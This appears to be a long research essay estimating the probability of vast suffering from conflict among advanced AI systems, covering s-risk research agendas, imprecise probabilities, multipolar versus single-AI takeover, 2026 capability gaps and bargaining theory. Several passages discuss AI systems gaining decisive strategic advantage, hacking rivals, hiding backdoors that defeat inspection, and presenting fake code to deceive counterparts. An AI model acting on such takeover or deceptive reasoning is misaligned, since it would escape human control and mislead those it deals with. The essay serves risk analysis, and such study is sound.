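What to work on also depends on how much the work would achieve. If a year's research would remove 1% of the risk from conflict but only 0.1% of the risk of extinction, the break-even probability falls from 0.003% to 0.0003%. DiGiovanni thinks additional work on s-risks may be especially valuable because so few people do it. Clifton thought preventing catastrophic conflict might be easier than ensuring that AI systems do everything else people want, though he gave reasons to doubt this.

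Ranking conflict as a high priority implies, at most, that researchers put its probability above some minimum. Calculating that minimum requires knowing how bad they consider the outcome and how much difference they expect their work to make. Even then, their estimate could be anywhere above it.

### Changes since 2024

The Center on Long-Term Risk has changed considerably since Clifton wrote his agenda, and he stepped down as executive director in January 2025. In its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), the organisation still described its research as mainly about reducing conflict and promoting cooperation involving powerful AI systems.

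The clearest change at the Center on Long-Term Risk is in its experiments. In *Measurement Research Agenda*, Mia Taylor wrote that the group was primarily concerned with the deliberate creation of suffering during conflict between advanced AI systems. She proposed measuring traits that could start or escalate a conflict, such as spite, vengefulness and a tendency to make large threats. The agenda's 2026 successor, *Model Persona Research Agenda*, also considers AI systems that want to cause suffering outside any conflict, and puts more emphasis on sadism and punitiveness. It concerns "personas", groups of traits that tend to occur together in a language model. Part of the motivation is that models sometimes become broadly malicious after narrow training, such as training on examples of cheating at tasks.

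This makes conflict a smaller part of the group's concerns, but it doesn't show that anyone there now considers it less likely. If conflict and sadism each had a 0.1% chance of causing an s-risk, adding sadism to the list would halve conflict's share and leave its probability at 0.1%. The group also chose personas partly because researchers can study them in current models. More tellingly, the group writes in its agenda that "no specific path to catastrophe stands out as particularly likely". This is hard to reconcile with a confident forecast of AI war, though conflict could still be one of the largest risks in expectation.

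A second group of projects is still directly about conflict. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), DiGiovanni wants AI systems to change their bargaining strategies in ways that leave every party better off, whatever their original strategies were. For example, A and B could agree that if their negotiations over the asteroids fail, they will simulate a war and honour the result instead of fighting a real one. Each would make the same demands as before, but failure would do far less damage.

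DiGiovanni thinks AI systems are likely to use such methods by default, but arguably not overwhelmingly likely, because early systems or their human overseers could make hasty commitments that rule the methods out. This may be the most useful recent judgment for estimating a probability. If the methods always prevent the suffering when AI systems use them, an 80% chance of use would reduce the risk to a fifth of what it would otherwise be, and a 99% chance would reduce it to a hundredth. DiGiovanni's wording is compatible with 80% but seems to count against 99%.

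The Center on Long-Term Risk has marked its *Priority areas* (2020) as an archive that no longer reflects its current work. However, its *Research* page describes Clifton's agenda as still influential, particularly for the work on bargaining, and lists plans to continue that work in 2027. The center's researchers have broadened their concerns, and DiGiovanni is fairly optimistic about one way of making conflict less harmful, but they have not withdrawn the judgment that catastrophic conflict deserves priority.

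These researchers have also become more interested in whether their work could backfire. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Plans* included a "strategic readiness" agenda for studying when and how interventions robustly reduce s-risks. This concern is closely related to a philosophical argument that could justify not giving a probability.

### The argument for imprecision

DiGiovanni has developed the argument in a series of essays on "unawareness", which means that many possible consequences of an action haven't occurred to anyone in much detail, if at all. A person betting on a horse race faces only ordinary uncertainty, because they can list the horses that might win, but someone estimating the effects of AI conflict over millions of years can't list the possibilities.

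His essays are about choosing between actions, but most of the reasoning applies to forecasts as well:

1. The probability of vast suffering from AI conflict depends on every way in which such conflict could start, end or cause harm.
2. Nobody has thought of all these ways. Caspar Oesterheld and Baumann developed the idea of a surrogate goal, a harmless goal that an AI adopts so that enemies will threaten it instead of something that matters. Anyone who made an estimate before then would have missed a reason for optimism. There are presumably other ideas, good and bad, that are still missing.
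3. There is no good reason to assume that the missing considerations cancel out. Discovering one of them would usually change one's view of the others, so an exact balance would be a coincidence.
4. Intuition can't fill the gap reliably. People's intuitions developed in familiar, local situations, and on a cosmic scale they may be wrong in systematic ways that averaging doesn't remove.
5. The evidence therefore doesn't support 0.1% over 0.2%, or perhaps even over 2%. An honest forecaster should have an imprecise probability, such as a range from 0.001% to 1%.

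Imprecise probabilities can make decisions much harder. DiGiovanni notes that work on aligning AI with human values could make conflict less likely, but could also increase the risk of a "near miss", in which an AI that is almost aligned creates suffering by mistake. Suppose that this work lowers the probability of an s-risk from conflict by 0.001 to 0.01 percentage points, raises the probability of one from a near miss by the same range, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. The net effect could then be anything from a 0.009-point reduction to a 0.009-point increase, so someone with these probabilities has no basis for saying whether the work helps.

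Clifton and DiGiovanni also wrote *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025) with two co-authors, and its abstract appears on the Center on Long-Term Risk's research page. They argue that people who judge actions by all their consequences should often consider themselves clueless about which option is best. They propose setting aside the consequences one is clueless about and deciding based on the rest. They say that this favours helping people in the near term over trying to improve the distant future, which is an awkward conclusion for the Center because it works on s-risks.

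### Whether decisions imply a probability anyway

The natural reply is that people who decline to state a probability still use one. A donor might consider a conflict 1,000 times as bad as extinction, think extinction has a 3% chance, and expect money to reduce both risks by the same proportion. Giving to prevent conflict rather than extinction then makes sense only if the probability of conflict is above 0.003%, and a donor who does so acts as if the probability is that high. It would be better to state the number so that other people can criticise it.

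The philosopher Adam Elga has a more formal version, in which imprecise probabilities allow people to turn down free money. Suppose someone's probability for an event ranges from 10% to 80%, and they get two offers in succession:

- Bet A loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't.

Bet A has an expected value of $12.50 at a probability of 10% and −$5 at 80%. Bet B has an expected value of −$7.50 at 10% and $10 at 80%. Since each bet has a positive expected value at one end of the range and a negative one at the other, a permissive rule for imprecise probabilities allows the person to refuse both. But taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Anyone with a single probability would accept at least one bet, because A is favourable below 60% and B above 40%.

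Defenders of imprecision can answer that a sensible person would plan for both bets together and see the guaranteed $5. Clifton, DiGiovanni and their co-authors similarly extend their theory to sequences of choices in a way that they say prevents such exploitation. The donor's choice implies only a minimum probability, not a best estimate, and only if the donor is trying to maximise expected value. Someone who can't rank two causes might choose the one that suits their skills, and that choice wouldn't show how likely they think the outcome is.

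Another objection is that because the evidence is vague, people should be uncertain about which precise probability to have. They could then average the candidates. With equal weights on 0.001%, 0.1% and 10%, the average is about 3.4%, nearly all of it from the highest figure, while the geometric mean is 0.1%. A forecaster can get a single number this way, but it depends largely on the choice of candidates, weights and averaging method, so much of the original arbitrariness seems to me to remain.

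The case for imprecision may also undermine its proponents' own rankings. Ranking conflict among the largest s-risks in expectation requires comparing its expected suffering with that of other causes. If the ranges for conflict, near misses and sadistic AI all overlap, the ranking is no better supported than a precise probability would be. Clifton made his rankings in 2019 and 2021, before this work on cluelessness, and the more recent statements that no path stands out fit that work better.

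Imprecision is also a reason to publish a range rather than nothing. A range of 0.01% to 5%, for example, would be too wide to settle most decisions, but it would still contradict the view that the risk is practically zero.

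## The case that the risk is negligible

People who think the risk is close to zero have published arguments but apparently no probability estimates. The closest thing to an estimate is a guess by 80,000 Hours that outcomes worse than extinction are very unlikely, and much less likely than extinction. This guess covers every cause of such outcomes, so 80,000 Hours presumably considers those caused by AI conflict at least as unlikely.

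### Indifferent goals

The most common argument is that an AI whose developers failed to give it human values would probably be indifferent to what we value rather than opposed to it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, compare the preferences of whoever controls the future with the ones we would have after careful reflection. The two sets are parallel if they agree, anti-parallel if future agents value exactly what we disvalue, and orthogonal if future agents value things we are neutral about. Because the space of possible preferences is vast, preferences that differ from ours are much more likely to be orthogonal than anti-parallel. A standard example is the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI that only wants to make paperclips, which people are neutral about, and has no particular aversion to flourishing life.

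Such an AI could still kill everyone. Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI with no interest in humanity would harvest the energy in living things as well as the sun's, since it doesn't have to choose between them. It would also have a reason to stop people from building a second superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, expects AI to cause extinction by default because it can pursue its goals better without people, not out of hatred. He gives humanity only about a 25–30% chance of reaching the better future he hopes for, so general optimism doesn't explain why he expects extinction rather than torment.

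A stronger version of the argument is that building a hell, even by accident, would take precise tools. Describing a good world to an AI takes a huge amount of information, which is one reason alignment is hard. Describing a hell might take about as much, because it requires the same knowledge of what people care about, with the sign reversed. Developers with crude tools would get an AI with more or less random goals, and developers with excellent tools could build the good world. Only tools in a narrow range between the two could produce a hell by accident. However, 80,000 Hours cites DiGiovanni's suggestion that disvalue is less complex than value. A flourishing future may need justice and beauty as well as happiness, whereas enough pain is terrible by itself. If so, the range may be wider than the argument assumes.

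The argument from indifferent goals mainly lowers the probability that conflict, if it happens, produces suffering. It also makes spite less likely, and therefore wars that no bargain could prevent. But an AI that is indifferent to suffering could still cause it as a means or a side effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that a war between AI systems has a 5% chance of causing vast suffering, with 1 percentage point coming from systems that want suffering and 4 from systems that don't. If the argument is completely right about goals, the chance falls to 4%. If the shares are reversed, it falls to 1%. The argument would bring the chance close to zero only if almost all of the risk came from malice, and the researchers most worried about conflict think the opposite.

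Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept much of this. They write that orthogonal preferences can have devastating side effects, especially if powerful agents don't care about the beings they affect. One of their examples is war, in which the loser can suffer more than the winner gains, even if the winner only wanted the loser's resources.

### Incentives against suffering

Besides indifference, the sceptical case relies on many agents actively wanting to prevent suffering. 80,000 Hours suggests that there may be strong incentives to prevent s-risks, and that agents in general seem to seek happiness and avoid suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that most people would prefer all humans and animals to be happy, other things being equal, while fewer have a general preference for suffering. Societies ban hurting (some) other people but not helping them. Humans cause a great deal of suffering, but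 mostly because they are indifferent or lazy rather than evil. Brauner and Grosse-Holz admit that all this is hard to quantify.

The philosopher William MacAskill makes a similar argument in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He reasons that people sometimes do something simply because it is good, but rarely because it is bad, and concludes that the best possible futures are much more likely than the worst.

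Unlike most sceptics, Brauner and Grosse-Holz also apply this kind of reasoning directly to conflict. They accept that if some powerful agents are altruistic and others are indifferent, blackmail could lead someone to create minds designed for extreme suffering. But because uncooperative acts are bad for everyone, they expect such scenarios to involve few resources.

This counts mainly against the condition that the suffering is vast, but a small amount of resources could still produce a great deal of suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz themselves think that minds designed for intense experience might be orders of magnitude more efficient at producing it than minds designed for work. If carrying out threats took a millionth of the resources of a civilisation with 100 billion stars, it would use 100,000 stars. At 10^25 minds per star, an estimate Sotala and Gloor cite, those stars could support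 10^30 victims. This easily meets the older definition of an s-risk, though perhaps not the later one.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz's claim is also about an average over possible futures, which doesn't determine a probability. An expected share of one millionth could mean that threats are certain to take a millionth of all resources, or that there is a 0.1% chance they take 0.1%. Someone could therefore agree with Brauner and Grosse-Holz about resources and still accept the bottom of Drescher's range.

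Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, grant MacAskill's claim about motives but reject his conclusion, because causing harm is easier than doing good. Anyone with a car could kill or injure many people by driving into a crowd, but nobody can save that many on an ordinary day. Terrible futures could therefore result from mistakes, side effects and badly chosen means. They add that even if the best future is more likely than the worst, a somewhat less extreme bad future could be the most likely of all.

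I think this reply is strong for harm in general but weaker for vast suffering. Harm is easy to cause because organisms and societies depend on many parts working together, so damage to one part can stop the whole from functioning. But such damage often kills the victims. To cause suffering on a cosmic scale, someone would probably have to keep the victims alive, or keep the simulations running, for a very long time, which also depends on many parts working together. So the ease of causing harm is a better reason to expect destructive wars than wars that cause vast suffering.

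### Super-cooperation

The argument that could lower an estimate the most is that very capable AI systems wouldn't fight at all. War wastes resources, so each side would gain from a settlement, and AI systems might be extremely good at finding one. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that the systems wouldn't need to care about each other to do this. They also argue that a civilisation that had avoided extinction and spread through space would probably be well coordinated. If so, the futures that could contain the most suffering would also tend to be the most peaceful.

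Allan Dafoe, who helped found the Cooperative AI Foundation, described an extreme version of this argument in an interview with 80,000 Hours, calling it the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, AI's skill at cooperation grows almost without limit as AI becomes more capable, until AI systems can solve global coordination problems.

AI systems could exchange far more information than human negotiators would have the patience for. An AI's owner could let others test it, and the testers could then expect exact copies to behave the same way. Rivals could also put their AI delegates in a sealed environment that outputs only a proposed deal or a notice that they reached none, so the delegates could talk freely without giving away secrets.

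The idea Dafoe finds most compelling comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. Two AI systems would jointly build a third, check that it didn't secretly favour either side, and hand power to it. In the asteroid dispute, A and B could build C, which would let A use most of the asteroids for computing and guarantee B that none of the computers would run suffering minds. This would prevent the war and put C in charge, so there would no longer be several comparable powers.

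People with very different expectations for humanity accept some version of this argument. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) responds to two examples. The Foresight Institute's book *Gaming the Future* presents a very optimistic view in which a variety of AI systems would cooperate and provide checks and balances like those in the US constitution. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, worries that AI systems would cooperate so well that they would function as one, leaving humans facing an unchecked power. If Yudkowsky is right, the outlook for humans is terrible, but a war between AI systems is unlikely.

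If the hypothesis is true, the probabilities of serious conflict and of suffering from it are close to zero. But they are that low only if the hypothesis is almost exactly true. Suppose that AI systems have 1,000 serious disputes over the long-term future, and each has an independent 99.9% chance of being settled. The chance that at least one turns into a conflict is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If each dispute instead has a 99.9999% chance of being settled, the chance of at least one conflict is about 0.1%. Both success rates would be very high by human standards. The risk of vast suffering would be lower in each case, since most of these conflicts might not cause it.

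Dafoe treats the hypothesis as something to test and gives several arguments against it. Humans understand each other partly because they share a biology and much of their culture, and a democracy's rivals can read its newspapers. An AI's goals might be much stranger. Most people wouldn't stake everything they own on a coin toss, but an AI that valued each extra unit of wealth equally might. An AI could build trust by letting a rival inspect its internal workings, but this could also give the rival an advantage in bargaining. The inspection might also be unreliable, because an AI could contain a backdoor, a hidden trigger that completely changes its behaviour. Shulman's proposal depends on being able to rule this out. AIs might therefore have an incentive to settle but be unable to do so, and game theory offers further reasons why rational parties might fail.

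Even if the hypothesis eventually comes true, there could first be a dangerous period when AI systems can do enormous damage but cannot yet make verified agreements. Dafoe expects AI developers to produce some cooperative skill by default, but he wants more work on it now so that it arrives earlier relative to other capabilities.

MacAskill's recent work is less reassuring about threats than his argument about motives might suggest. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which he wrote with Fin Moorhouse, suggests that superintelligence could make "iron-clad contracts" possible. But they also write that even small risks of carried-out threats could greatly reduce the expected value of the future. They don't think it's obvious that a legal system that reliably prevented such threats would be stable or acceptable to everyone. Forethought's summary, *Will morally motivated actors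 steer us towards a near-best future?*, warns that if nobody prevents threats, the future could "even end up worse than nothing". MacAskill and Moorhouse give no probability for this and say they haven't looked into threats in much depth.

### No precedent

The simplest argument is that conflict among AI systems has never caused suffering of this kind, and there is no direct evidence that it will. This lack of evidence counts against all four conditions, since nobody has yet seen several superintelligent systems coexist, let alone fight. Even DiGiovanni accepts it as a reason for low estimates.

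One way to see how much this should lower an estimate is Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for events with no other information. If something has not happened in n trials, the rule gives it a probability of 1/(n + 2) on the next one. The answer for the next century depends on which part of the past counts:

| Period without such an event | Centuries | Probability for the next century |
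|---|---|---|
| Industrial history (200 years) | 2 | 25% |
| Civilisation (10,000 years) | 100 | About 1% |
| Human existence (100,000 years) | 1,000 | About 0.1% |

None of these is a sensible estimate of the risk from AI conflict, because the rule gives the same answer for anything that has never happened, however absurd. But the table shows that the lack of precedent alone can't justify a probability as low as one in a million. Justifying a number that low would take an argument about how AI systems would behave. The historical record is also less reassuring than it looks, because nobody in those centuries had the technology to cause suffering on a cosmic scale.

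80,000 Hours lists factory farming, wild animal suffering and slavery as precedents for s-risks. Factory farming shows that enormous suffering can continue even though hardly anyone wants it for its own sake, which weakens the argument from incentives. But in factory farming, powerful agents exploit powerless ones rather than fight each other, and wild animal suffering needs no powerful agent. These precedents are therefore better evidence for s-risks in general than for s-risks from conflict. A sceptic could also point to the long-term decline in human cruelty and violence that Brauner and Grosse-Holz describe.

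### Less likely than extinction, or small enough to ignore

DiGiovanni accepts that the worst s-risks are much less likely than extinction, but not that they are small enough to ignore, which is a much stronger claim. If extinction from AI has a 3% chance, risks of 0.03% and 0.00003% are both much less likely, although the first is a thousand times the second.

80,000 Hours only partly supports the second claim. It focuses more on extinction partly because it considers outcomes worse than extinction unlikely. But it says that so few people have studied s-risks that it is hard to know how likely they are, and that working on them could be among the best ways to improve the long-term future.

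A negligible estimate also requires a lot of confidence in the sceptical arguments. Suppose someone would put the risk at 1% if super-cooperation were false and at zero if it were true. If they are 90% sure it is true, their estimate should be 0.1 × 1% = 0.1%. If they are 99% sure, it should be 0.01%. For an estimate of one in a million, they would have to be 99.99% sure.

Combining several arguments can lower the estimate further, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. The arguments from indifferent goals and from incentives are both weaker for suffering that an AI causes as a means to something else, so multiplying their reductions together would probably give too low an estimate. The super-cooperation argument combines better with either of them because it concerns whether AI systems fight, not what happens to the victims if they do.

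## Whether several AI systems will hold comparable power

The super-cooperation argument assumes that several powerful AI systems exist and make peace. If one system took control before it had a serious rival, there would also be no war among AI systems.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case that a single AI project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough for complete world domination. Whether any project does so depends largely on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this takes days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before the second one starts. If it takes decades, many projects could make the transition at the same time. Bostrom thought that a transition lasting months or years could lead to either outcome.

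A lead over rivals does not by itself result in dominance. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to take over the world. Bostrom thought an AI might be less restrained, partly because it would not have to worry about the loyalty of its subordinates.

In a multipolar scenario, progress is gradual, and rivals stay close in capability because they use similar methods and hardware and learn from each other. Power is then divided among them, much as it is among states today.

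### How close is close enough

A conflict among AI systems of unequal power could still cause vast suffering if none of them can disarm the others before they do enormous harm.

Lanchester's square law, a simple model of battle, shows how much the balance of power affects the damage. Suppose both sides have equally good units and every unit can fire at any enemy. If the stronger side starts with 100 units and the weaker side with w, the stronger side has √(100² − w²) left after destroying the weaker side.

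| Weaker side's units | Stronger side's units at the end | Stronger side's losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.995 | 0.005% |
| 50 | 86.6 | 13.4% |
| 90 | 43.6 | 56.4% |
| 99 | 14.1 | 85.9% |

This seems to contradict Drescher's claim, in *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?*, that an uncooperative system with about 1% of the others' power could start a war. In the model, such a system can start a fight, but it loses almost immediately and does hardly any damage. To do serious damage, it would need some advantage that the model leaves out.

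A weak AI system might have allies. In 1914, a dispute between Austria-Hungary and much smaller Serbia became a world war because great powers joined both sides. A conflict between AI systems could grow this way only if there were already at least two strong systems. If a single rival held 99% of the power and the weak system held the rest, the weak system would have no potential allies.

The weaker system might instead have hostages. The harm would then depend on how many minds it can run and how long the stronger system takes to stop it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of the computing power on Earth could run 100 million minds at human speed, and the stronger system needs a week to shut them down. Together, the victims would experience about 1.9 million years. That would be horrific, but the eight billion people alive today together experience about 22 million years every day.

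The same 1% is far more dangerous in a civilisation that has spread across a galaxy of 100 billion stars. It would be a billion stars, which could support 10^34 minds at the 10^25 per star that Sotala and Gloor cite. Help might also take tens of thousands of years to arrive, because the galaxy is about 100,000 light years across. Drescher's claim is therefore plausible for the distant future, but her estimate covers only the period up to shortly after superintelligence arrives, when a system that weak would probably need allies to cause vast suffering.

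### The gaps in late 2026

The leading companies' models are currently very close in ability. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests of AI ability into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place with 169 points, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had scored only 157 in early September, so a company can catch up quickly. By November two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, were roughly tied at the top. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither could do Epoch's own work to the standard it expects of employees.

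AI systems with the same overall score can still differ in particular fields, with one ahead of another. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, below the 167 scored by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, first on their own test of economically valuable work but consider it bad at software engineering. A lead in software engineering may matter more than one in most other fields, because AI companies can use software engineering ability to build better AI.

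Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a few months behind proprietary ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag from the date when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind by this measure, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. On Epoch AI's index, the average lag since January 2026 has been four months.

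The real gap is probably larger. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. In *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, open models were 4–6 months behind on tests with public questions but 8–10 months behind on those with private questions. Developers may be tuning their models to the public questions. In cybersecurity, which is closer to military power than most of what these tests measure, Mantell and Stewart report a lag of 6–7 months.

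All these gaps are short by the standards of most military technology. If AI kept improving at its present speed, a lead of a few months would probably not let anyone take over the world.

### What automated research could do to a lead

AI may not keep improving at its present speed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as before. They calculate that AI itself accounts for a 1.7-fold speed-up.

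Suppose company X is three months ahead of company Y and, on 1 January, automates its research, which makes its progress ten times as fast.

1. Y reaches the same point on 1 April. By then X has made 30 months of progress at the old rate, so its lead in ability is ten times what it was, although it is still three months ahead by the calendar.
2. If Y speeds up by the same factor, X's lead stays at 30 months' worth of progress.
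3. If both companies hit a limit, such as a shortage of chips, after 60 months' worth of progress, X reaches it on 1 July and Y on 1 October. They are then level again.

X therefore has a large advantage for several months and then loses it. Whether the advantage is decisive depends on what X can do in that time. A very capable AI may design a better weapon in an afternoon, but building thousands of copies takes factories, and Y's government may notice. So a lead in research might not automatically become a lead in power. However, X might not need weapons if it could break into Y's computers and stop Y's research.

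The lead could also last longer if X kept its best models to itself, so that Y couldn't learn from them. Companies with closed models might also gain an advantage over those with open models by training directly on feedback from their users (Interconnects, *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, 2026).

Theft could close the gap. If a company builds an automated researcher soon, Lifland and colleagues expect that China could probably steal the method for training it, and perhaps the model itself. A pause could also close the gap, if the leader stopped and its rivals didn't. The METR estimate doesn't show whether the gap is growing or shrinking, because it covers only Anthropic. If OpenAI has sped up by the same amount, neither company is pulling ahead in calendar time.

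### From companies to AI systems

Even if the companies remained about equally capable, this would be weak evidence that later AI systems will hold comparable power. Companies are close today partly because they buy similar chips, read the same research and hire each other's staff. These conditions may not continue once AI systems do the research in secret. A government could also merge its country's AI projects, and the systems could merge by building a joint successor, as in Shulman's proposal.

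Several powers could emerge even after one company or AI gains a decisive lead. A company that beat all its competitors might sell its model to governments hostile to each other. If an AI settled distant stars, its colonies might develop different goals over a few thousand years.

Counting AI systems is also harder than counting companies, because one company can run millions of copies of a model, and whether those copies are potential rivals depends on what they want. If every copy wants as many paperclips as possible to exist, it makes no difference which copy makes them. But if each copy wants to own paperclips itself, two identical copies have as much reason to fight as two unrelated systems. Copies can also end up on opposite sides because they work for different owners. If China stole an American model and retrained it to serve the Chinese government, the two versions would have different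 loyalties but otherwise be nearly identical.

Similarity also affects Drescher's argument. The 94% chance of at least one uncooperative system among 55 assumed that the systems were independent. If they are all copies of five models, and copies of the same model are either all cooperative or all uncooperative, the probability falls to about 23%, because there are only five independent chances of an uncooperative model. The failure would be worse, however, since every copy of that model would have the same flaw.

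### Probabilities of a multipolar outcome

Drescher puts the probability of a multipolar takeoff at maybe 90%, but such a takeoff may not lead to a lasting multipolar world. If half of multipolar takeoffs soon ended with one system or coalition in charge, the probability of a lasting multipolar outcome would be 45%. Her estimate also depends on what counts as a power. Several systems are more likely to each have at least 1% of the leader's power than to be near parity with it, and in Lanchester's model the stronger side suffers heavy losses only when the sides are near parity.

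The 2020 survey of safety and governance researchers provides some indirect evidence. The median estimates were similar for its scenario in which a single AI takes over the world and its scenario with several AIs, so respondents as a group didn't clearly consider either more likely. However, the survey left out futures in which several AI systems coexist without a catastrophe.

The evidence from 2026 seems to support a fairly high probability that several systems will be comparably powerful when automated research begins, but much less confidence about what happens a year later. A probability of 30% to 80% seems reasonable for a multipolar outcome that lasts long enough for a serious war. This uncertainty has a limited effect on the final estimate. Lowering the probability from 80% to 30% divides the estimate by less than three, and even lowering it from 90% to 10% divides the estimate by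 only nine.

### Other civilisations

A single winner on Earth would still not bring the risk to zero, because it might eventually meet an AI that another civilisation had built. If a is the probability of vast suffering from conflict when Earth has several powers, and b is the same probability when Earth's only power meets a foreign one, then:

P(vast suffering from AI conflict) = P(several powers) × a + P(one power) × P(it meets another) × b

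This leaves out encounters in futures where Earth has several powers. Suppose a and b are both 1% and the chance of a meeting is 20%. If Earth is equally likely to have one power or several, the total is 0.5% + 0.1% = 0.6%. If a single power is 99% certain, the total falls only to about 0.2%, nearly all from the encounter with another civilisation. If the chance of a meeting were also only one in 10,000, the total would be about 0.01%, nearly all from the remaining 1% chance of several powers on Earth.

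Nobody knows how likely a meeting is. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, found a substantial probability that humans are alone in the observable universe. Robin Hanson and colleagues thought other civilisations more likely, and estimated in 2021 that an expanding human civilisation might meet another in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. That is far outside the period Drescher's estimate covers.

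## Whether capable AI systems would fail to avoid conflict

War destroys resources that the two sides could have shared. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) considered this the central puzzle about war. Both sides know in advance that fighting is costly, so they should be able to find a settlement that each prefers to war. Some wars happen because leaders are irrational, and others because leaders enjoy the gains while soldiers and citizens bear the costs. Fearon asked why rational leaders who bear the costs themselves might still fight. If such leaders might fight, greater intelligence alone won't keep AI systems at peace.

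### The bargaining model

Suppose A and B both want 100 units of some resource. If they fight, each has a 50% chance of winning all of it, and each loses 10 units in the fighting. Each side then expects 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 units from war. Any split from 40–60 to 60–40 is therefore at least as good as war for both sides. This bargaining range exists because war would waste 20 units.

Now suppose each side privately believes it has a 70% chance of winning. Each expects 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 units from war and won't accept less. Their demands total 120, so no split of 100 units satisfies both.

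In general, two sides that care only about the average result have no acceptable split if:

(A's estimate of its own chance + B's estimate of its own chance − 1) × stakes > combined cost of war

In the example, 0.4 × 100 = 40, which is more than the combined losses of 20. If each side's losses from war were 30 units instead of 10, each would expect only 40 from fighting, and they could settle despite their overconfidence. It therefore takes a bigger disagreement to start a very destructive war. But only losses that the two sides expect and care about have this effect. If neither cares about the minds that would suffer in a war, that suffering gives them no reason to settle.

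The model also assumes that A and B can divide the resource. Fearon doubts that indivisible stakes explain many wars, because the parties can usually pay each other or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. If A and B each needed at least 80 units for some project and had no use for less, they could toss a coin for all 100. Each would have the same 50% chance as in a war, without the losses from fighting, but the loser would have to honour the result.

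*When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) applies Fearon's puzzle to AI. The possible causes of conflict are private information, an inability to commit, miscoordination, and preferences for conflict itself.

### Private information

Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty. The two estimates added up to well over 100%. According to Fearon, much of the disagreement came from what Japan knew about its own army and had learned about Russia's. Japan couldn't just tell the Russians how good its forces were, because they would have had no reason to believe it.

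War can also break out when both sides agree about their chances. Suppose A and B each have a 50% chance of winning 100 units, and war would cost A 10 units. A can make one take-it-or-leave-it demand, but it doesn't know what war would cost B. There is a 40% chance that the cost is 10 units, in which case B will accept 40, and a 60% chance that it is 30 units, in which case B will accept 20.

- If A demands 60, B accepts in either case, and A gets 60.
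- If A demands 80, B accepts if war would cost it 30 and fights if war would cost it 10. A expects 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 40 = 64.

A does better on average by demanding 80, although this carries a 40% risk of war. B can't remove the risk by announcing that war would cost it only 10 units, because it would make the same announcement if the cost were 30. It could do something expensive to prove its resolve, such as mobilising its forces. But Fearon points out that such signals are often convincing because they create a real risk of war.

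Greater intelligence would help agents avoid mistakes in reasoning. Two perfectly rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate of who would win. But A made no mistake in the example, so a more intelligent A would make the same demand.

Inspecting code could do more. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton study agents that can see how each other's programs work and disclose information conditionally. B could reveal its true cost only if A's program would respond by offering 40 units instead of using the information against B. This would prevent the war in the example. It wouldn't help if B handed over a fake copy of its program, or if the secret was a hidden factory that B's code wouldn't reveal.

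The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that AIs and humans would be unusually likely to disagree about their chances of winning a war, because test scores don't translate into a probability of victory, the weapons would be unfamiliar, and there would be no earlier wars of the same kind to learn from. These problems would also affect the first war between AI systems. Some of his other reasons apply only when humans are involved, such as his expectation that people will underestimate AIs because they see them as mere servants. Two AI systems with similar training might also analyse evidence similarly, which should make them less likely to disagree.

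### Promises that nobody can rely on

A settlement can also fail because one side will later have a reason to break it. Suppose A and B have 100 units to divide this year and another 100 next year. A would have an 80% chance of winning a war this year but only a 20% chance next year, because B is improving quickly. Each side would lose 10 units in a war, and the winner of a war this year would take both years' units.

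- If A attacks now, it expects 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 units.
- If A keeps the peace, B can give it at most 100 units this year. Next year B will expect 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 units from war, so A can't get more than 30. Its total is at most 130.

A therefore attacks. Both sides would have preferred a deal in which A got 160 units over the two years and B got 40, since war gives A only 150 on average and B only 30. But A would have to rely on B to hand over 60 units next year, when B could get far more by threatening war.

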